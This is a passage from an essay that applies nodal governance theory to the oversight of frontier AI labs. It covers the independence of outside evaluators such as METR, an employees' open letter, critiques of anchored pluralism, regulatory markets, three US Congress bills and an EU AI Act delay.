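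Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he says it falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Like METR's right to disclose redactions, it helps readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

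Whoever grants access can usually end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The October terms came a month later, but a promise not to veto reports doesn't oblige a lab to keep its evaluators. At OpenAI, the pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce will expire unless the company agrees to extend them. Bank supervisors are in a much stronger position because a bank can't choose to end its regulator's oversight.

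Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The ties may help METR understand what it is evaluating, and few people without any connection to the labs have the necessary skills. But they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a mild conclusion is based on the evidence or influenced by friendship with lab employees.

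Money raises a similar problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client's fees, but a smaller firm might find it hard to criticise a customer as large as Anthropic. The labs also choose their evaluators, so even one that takes no money from them, such as METR, has to remain acceptable to them.

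### The employees' letter

Lab employees have tried to enrol the US government, a stronger actor than any evaluator. On 28 July 2026 they published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask it to slow development yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to do so if that ever becomes necessary.

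The signatories needed a government because labs compete with each other. Employees who persuaded their own company to slow down could not make its competitors do the same, and the company might lose its lead without making anyone safer. A government can restrain every lab in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments about labs elsewhere. The companies of the Intellectual Property Committee had also needed governments to bind others, but the signatories were asking for the means to restrain their own industry.

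The letter is a less clear example of employees governing their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The labs may have been enrolling the government through their staff as much as the staff were enrolling it themselves. A slowdown could also suit companies already in the lead, depending on how a government designed it. Employees would show more independent power if they got a government to do something their managers opposed.

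The letter put many insiders on record, which may have made it easier for politicians to take the subject seriously. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the letter's language and presented evaluators inside the labs as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But the Hugging Face attack became a public scandal in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to the letter.

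### Is there a command centre?

Drahos's superstructural nodes pool the resources of several networks for a common plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, brings competing labs together, but that is weak evidence that it is a superstructural node. The Intellectual Property Committee brought companies together and also changed what governments were willing to negotiate. To show that the Forum plays a comparable role, a researcher would have to trace a decision by a government or an evaluator back to a plan that the Forum's members made there.

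METR has a wider range of ties. It works with competing labs, is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the American standards agency. Its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. For its Frontier Risk Report, several companies contributed secret information to a single public assessment. But METR is better described as connecting these networks than as commanding them. It can't direct the companies to a common plan, and each of them decided what it would let METR disclose.

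The labs could also weaken that link. One measure that Reuters says was under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for any one evaluator to compare labs or notice a problem they share.

The White House is more plausibly directing a common plan. Anthropic signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling commitments under the same accord. The two companies might have let outsiders in anyway, given what Amodei and Altman had already promised. If the accord was what persuaded them, the node that did so was part of a state.

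## Does a governance network need the state to anchor it?

Critics of nodal governance theory mainly complain that it underrates the state. Some think it misdescribes what states do, while others fear what would happen if people acted on it. Most of these critics study policing, and they were not writing about AI, but they would not be surprised to find the White House behind the labs' promises.

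### Anchored pluralism

In *The democratic governance of security*, Loader and Walker (2007) accept that many bodies besides the police provide security. They defend what they call anchored pluralism, which Holley and Shearing present as a test of legitimacy. These bodies may govern, but only if a state authorises and oversees them, and that state must get its authority from a legitimate political process. Within those limits, Loader and Walker want as much variety as possible, inside the state's institutions and among the organisations outside them.

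They regard security as a public good, and the shopping centre example from the start of the theory shows why providing it might require a state. Suppose the owner bans a teenager for stealing and he starts stealing in the street outside. The ban protects the tenants, who pay for the guards, but moves the problem to people who don't. Those people have no say over the owner, but they can vote for a government that looks after both the street and the shops.

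Loader and Walker concede that the state's vices, which include meddling, partisanship and being "idiotic and stubborn", shape the politics of security more often than its virtues do. Examples of bad states don't refute them, because their claim is about what only a state can provide. But that claim offers little to people whose state is bad. When the peace committees began, three years after the end of apartheid, many township residents had good reason to distrust the police.

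### One node among many?

Adam Crawford and Stuart Lister argued in 2004 that the state is more than one node among many. According to Holley and Shearing, they see it as still pivotal because of its symbolic power and its capacity to regulate others. One could go further and say that, in terms of the theory's four elements, the state is present in the institutions of almost every other node. The shopping centre, for example, depends on property law and also on company law, without which its management company could not exist. A map that shows the state as just another circle, even a very large one, would leave out its presence in the other nodes.

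Ian Cook, who studied business improvement districts in England, criticized nodal studies in 2010 for "excessive localism". He found that they almost always look at "horizontal" networks and ignore "vertical" ties to actors at other scales, such as national governments. John Kerr raised a similar worry after using the nodal framework to study the protection of art in London. He wrote that researchers should avoid "private fetishism" as well as "state fetishism", because the public sector is responsible for a huge amount of the city's art.

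Shearing thinks many critics have misread him. He and Les Johnston had written that the police, and the state more generally, should be regarded analytically as one node among many. In *Policing our future*, Shearing (2007) says they never meant that the state is, or should be, no more influential than other nodes. He calls nodal governance "a very limited empirical claim" that governance takes place through nodes and the arrangements between them. He leaves the nodes' relative influence to research.

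This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theory makes all nodes equal. It doesn't answer Cook, whose complaint was about where researchers look rather than what the theory permits. That complaint doesn't apply to Drahos's study of TRIPS, which follows a company's campaign up to national governments. The reply also makes such a limited claim that it is very hard to disprove, so nearly all the explanation has to come from the case studies.

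Shearing makes a bolder claim, using a borrowed distinction between steering, which is deciding what governance should aim at, and rowing, which is doing the work. Governments that contract out services want others to row while they keep steering. He argues that powerful bodies outside the state, often corporations, now steer as well, and that this less noticed change has been more important than contracting out. If he is right, anchored pluralists need to explain how a state could regain control over organisations that already set their own aims.

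### The danger of handing over power

Lucia Zedner warns of vigilantes, private vengeance and the vilification of particular groups. J. Wright and Brian Head, whom Holley and Shearing also cite, see a risk that nodal thinking may unintentionally weaken state institutions and lend legitimacy to nodes whose virtue is uncertain. These are objections to proposals to give such nodes more power rather than to nodal theory as a description of governance.

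Holley and Shearing reply that nodal thinking can strengthen weak public bodies, as when a poor country's patent office enrols outside health experts to help examine applications. This shows that the approach needn't weaken the state, but not how often it would help. Enrolling health experts is also much safer than having a neighbourhood take over its own policing.

Davies and Spicer (2015) make a broader criticism in *Interrogating Networks*. They object to "network-boosterism", the habit of claiming that networks have multiplied, run on trust, and adapt better than bureaucracies or markets. They point out that official bodies created many of these supposed networks. Davies had studied partnerships between officials and residents in the British cities of Dundee and Hull, where officials kept dissent out to deliver government policy efficiently. The two sides used the same phrases, such as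 "social inclusion", without understanding each other. In the health service, other researchers found clinical networks that existed largely on paper. Members used them to win government money and approval but otherwise carried on much as before.

Davies and Spicer exempt from their criticism research that treats networks as structures of power, and Drahos's account of TRIPS surely qualifies. Their evidence is harder to reconcile with the hope that networks will empower poor communities, because the partnerships in Dundee and Hull also brought residents into governing. That is a reason to ask who created any given network and who can close it down.

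### Which state?

It is usually obvious which state could anchor the governance of a shopping centre. It is less obvious for frontier AI, because labs in several countries offer their models to users around the world and there is no world government to oversee them. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

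Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider such plans premature. They prefer a "network of networks" made up of governments, intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD, AI safety institutes, standards organisations, companies and civil society. They argue that overlapping efforts make governance more resilient, just as the internet keeps working because data can take another route if one fails. They also see these efforts as natural experiments, in which some succeed and others fail. AI also changes too fast, and countries' interests differ too much, for a single body to keep up. On military AI, for example, no broad agreement is possible until the United States and China agree.

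Kerry and colleagues' best precedent is ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the internet's domain names. It now answers to "the stakeholders of the internet" rather than to any government, under a scheme that Kerry helped to develop, first as an official and then as a lawyer. But a US agency appointed ICANN's first board, and the American government later chose to give up its oversight, so ICANN had a state anchor before it outgrew it. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader questions of public policy than domain names do and so needs more involvement from policymakers. They also admit that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

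If an AI system causes a catastrophe, it may be impossible to add safety afterwards. Natural experiments are a good way to learn when failures are small, but having many overlapping forums doesn't help much if none of them can stop a dangerous release. A distributed system can also include states. Most of the bodies in this network of networks are governments or were created by them, so a supporter of anchored pluralism could accept it, provided that at least one state in it had the power to stop a lab.

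*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), an earlier study by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, gives a more balanced account of the trade-offs, drawing on the history of international institutions in fields such as trade and the environment. A central body has more political power, and it saves small countries the expense of sending delegates to many forums. But it can be slow to set up and hard to change. It also faces a dilemma, because strict rules deter countries from joining and lax ones achieve little.

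A well-designed central body could also discourage forum shopping, in which a country takes an issue to whichever institution suits it best, as the United States did with intellectual property, though Cihon and colleagues noted that forum shopping can sometimes be useful. They concluded that a good central institution could be better than fragmentation, but that getting locked into a bad one could be worse. They advised watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves. They also expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and almost seven years later AI still has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors.

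### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way for a state to set the direction of regulation while private organisations carry it out. Clark worked at OpenAI when they published the first version in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters.

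Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. The regulators choose their own methods and compete to find ones that work at a reasonable cost. METR's position would be quite different under such a law, because a lab that didn't want to work with it would have to hire another licensed regulator.

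A company that chooses and pays its private regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The regulator may then come to serve the industry it is meant to control, a problem known as capture. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must regulate the regulators. It would check whether each one was achieving the required outcomes and withdraw the licences of those that weren't, so a regulator that was lenient with its clients would risk losing its whole business.

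Credit ratings show how state recognition of private regulators can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The American government had formally recognised the big agencies, but that did not keep them honest. Hadfield and Clark's remedy goes further than recognition because the government would also check results. That should work for self-driving cars, whose crashes a government can count. It is much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, since a careless regulator and a careful one could both report a perfect record for years. The government would have to measure something else, such as how often a lab's monitoring catches a deliberate test attack, and it would need its own experts to do that well.

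### Three bills in Congress

American legislators are now considering how much of this work the state should do itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger laws in individual states.

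| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |

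Any of these would give the state a power that outside evaluators lack. METR, for example, can publish a worrying report but can't stop a release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but said that only legislation could require every company to have them.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts resemble regulatory markets in leaving the examination to independent organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, the state would do this work itself as well as direct it. The Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against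 third parties. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

The FRONTIER Act has changed substantially since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original aim as uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private market meant to oversee companies' safety work would take years to set up. Until then,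 the labs would have had less oversight than before. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act was still a draft. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control.

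### What governments are already doing

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the EU has postponed an important part of it, the duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier labs, began to apply in August 2025. Even so, the delay shows that authorising a regulator in law doesn't guarantee that it will act on time.

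On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegation. A lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm it concerns, but it allows the state to seek a court order forcing the company to hand over documents it would rather keep, which METR could not do during its six days at OpenAI.

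The White House has acted without waiting for a statute. Its SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. So the federal government already has more influence over frontier AI than the lack of a law would suggest. But an informal policy is a weak anchor, because a president can drop it far more easily than Congress can repeal an act.

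### Who would capture whom?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei asked for a law that would bind his own company. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

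Strict rules can help the companies that ask for them. Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices, and a new competitor might struggle to afford the same scrutiny. But strict rules could also let a government halt Anthropic's training, which would be odd for the company to want if it expected to control the regulator.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers is better evidence for the charge. *Politico* published a leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his November plan, Amodei asks for much more. Legislators will be able to tell which of the two the company wants by watching what it lobbies for.

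Capture is a problem for anchored pluralism because a state that serves the labs can't hold them to account. Loader and Walker's call for variety inside the state as well as outside it is a partial answer. A lab that wins over the Commerce Department still has to deal with the courts, Congress and California. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal law. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a lab that persuaded Congress to go easy on it could have escaped stricter state laws too, but under the three current proposals it would still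 have to persuade California.
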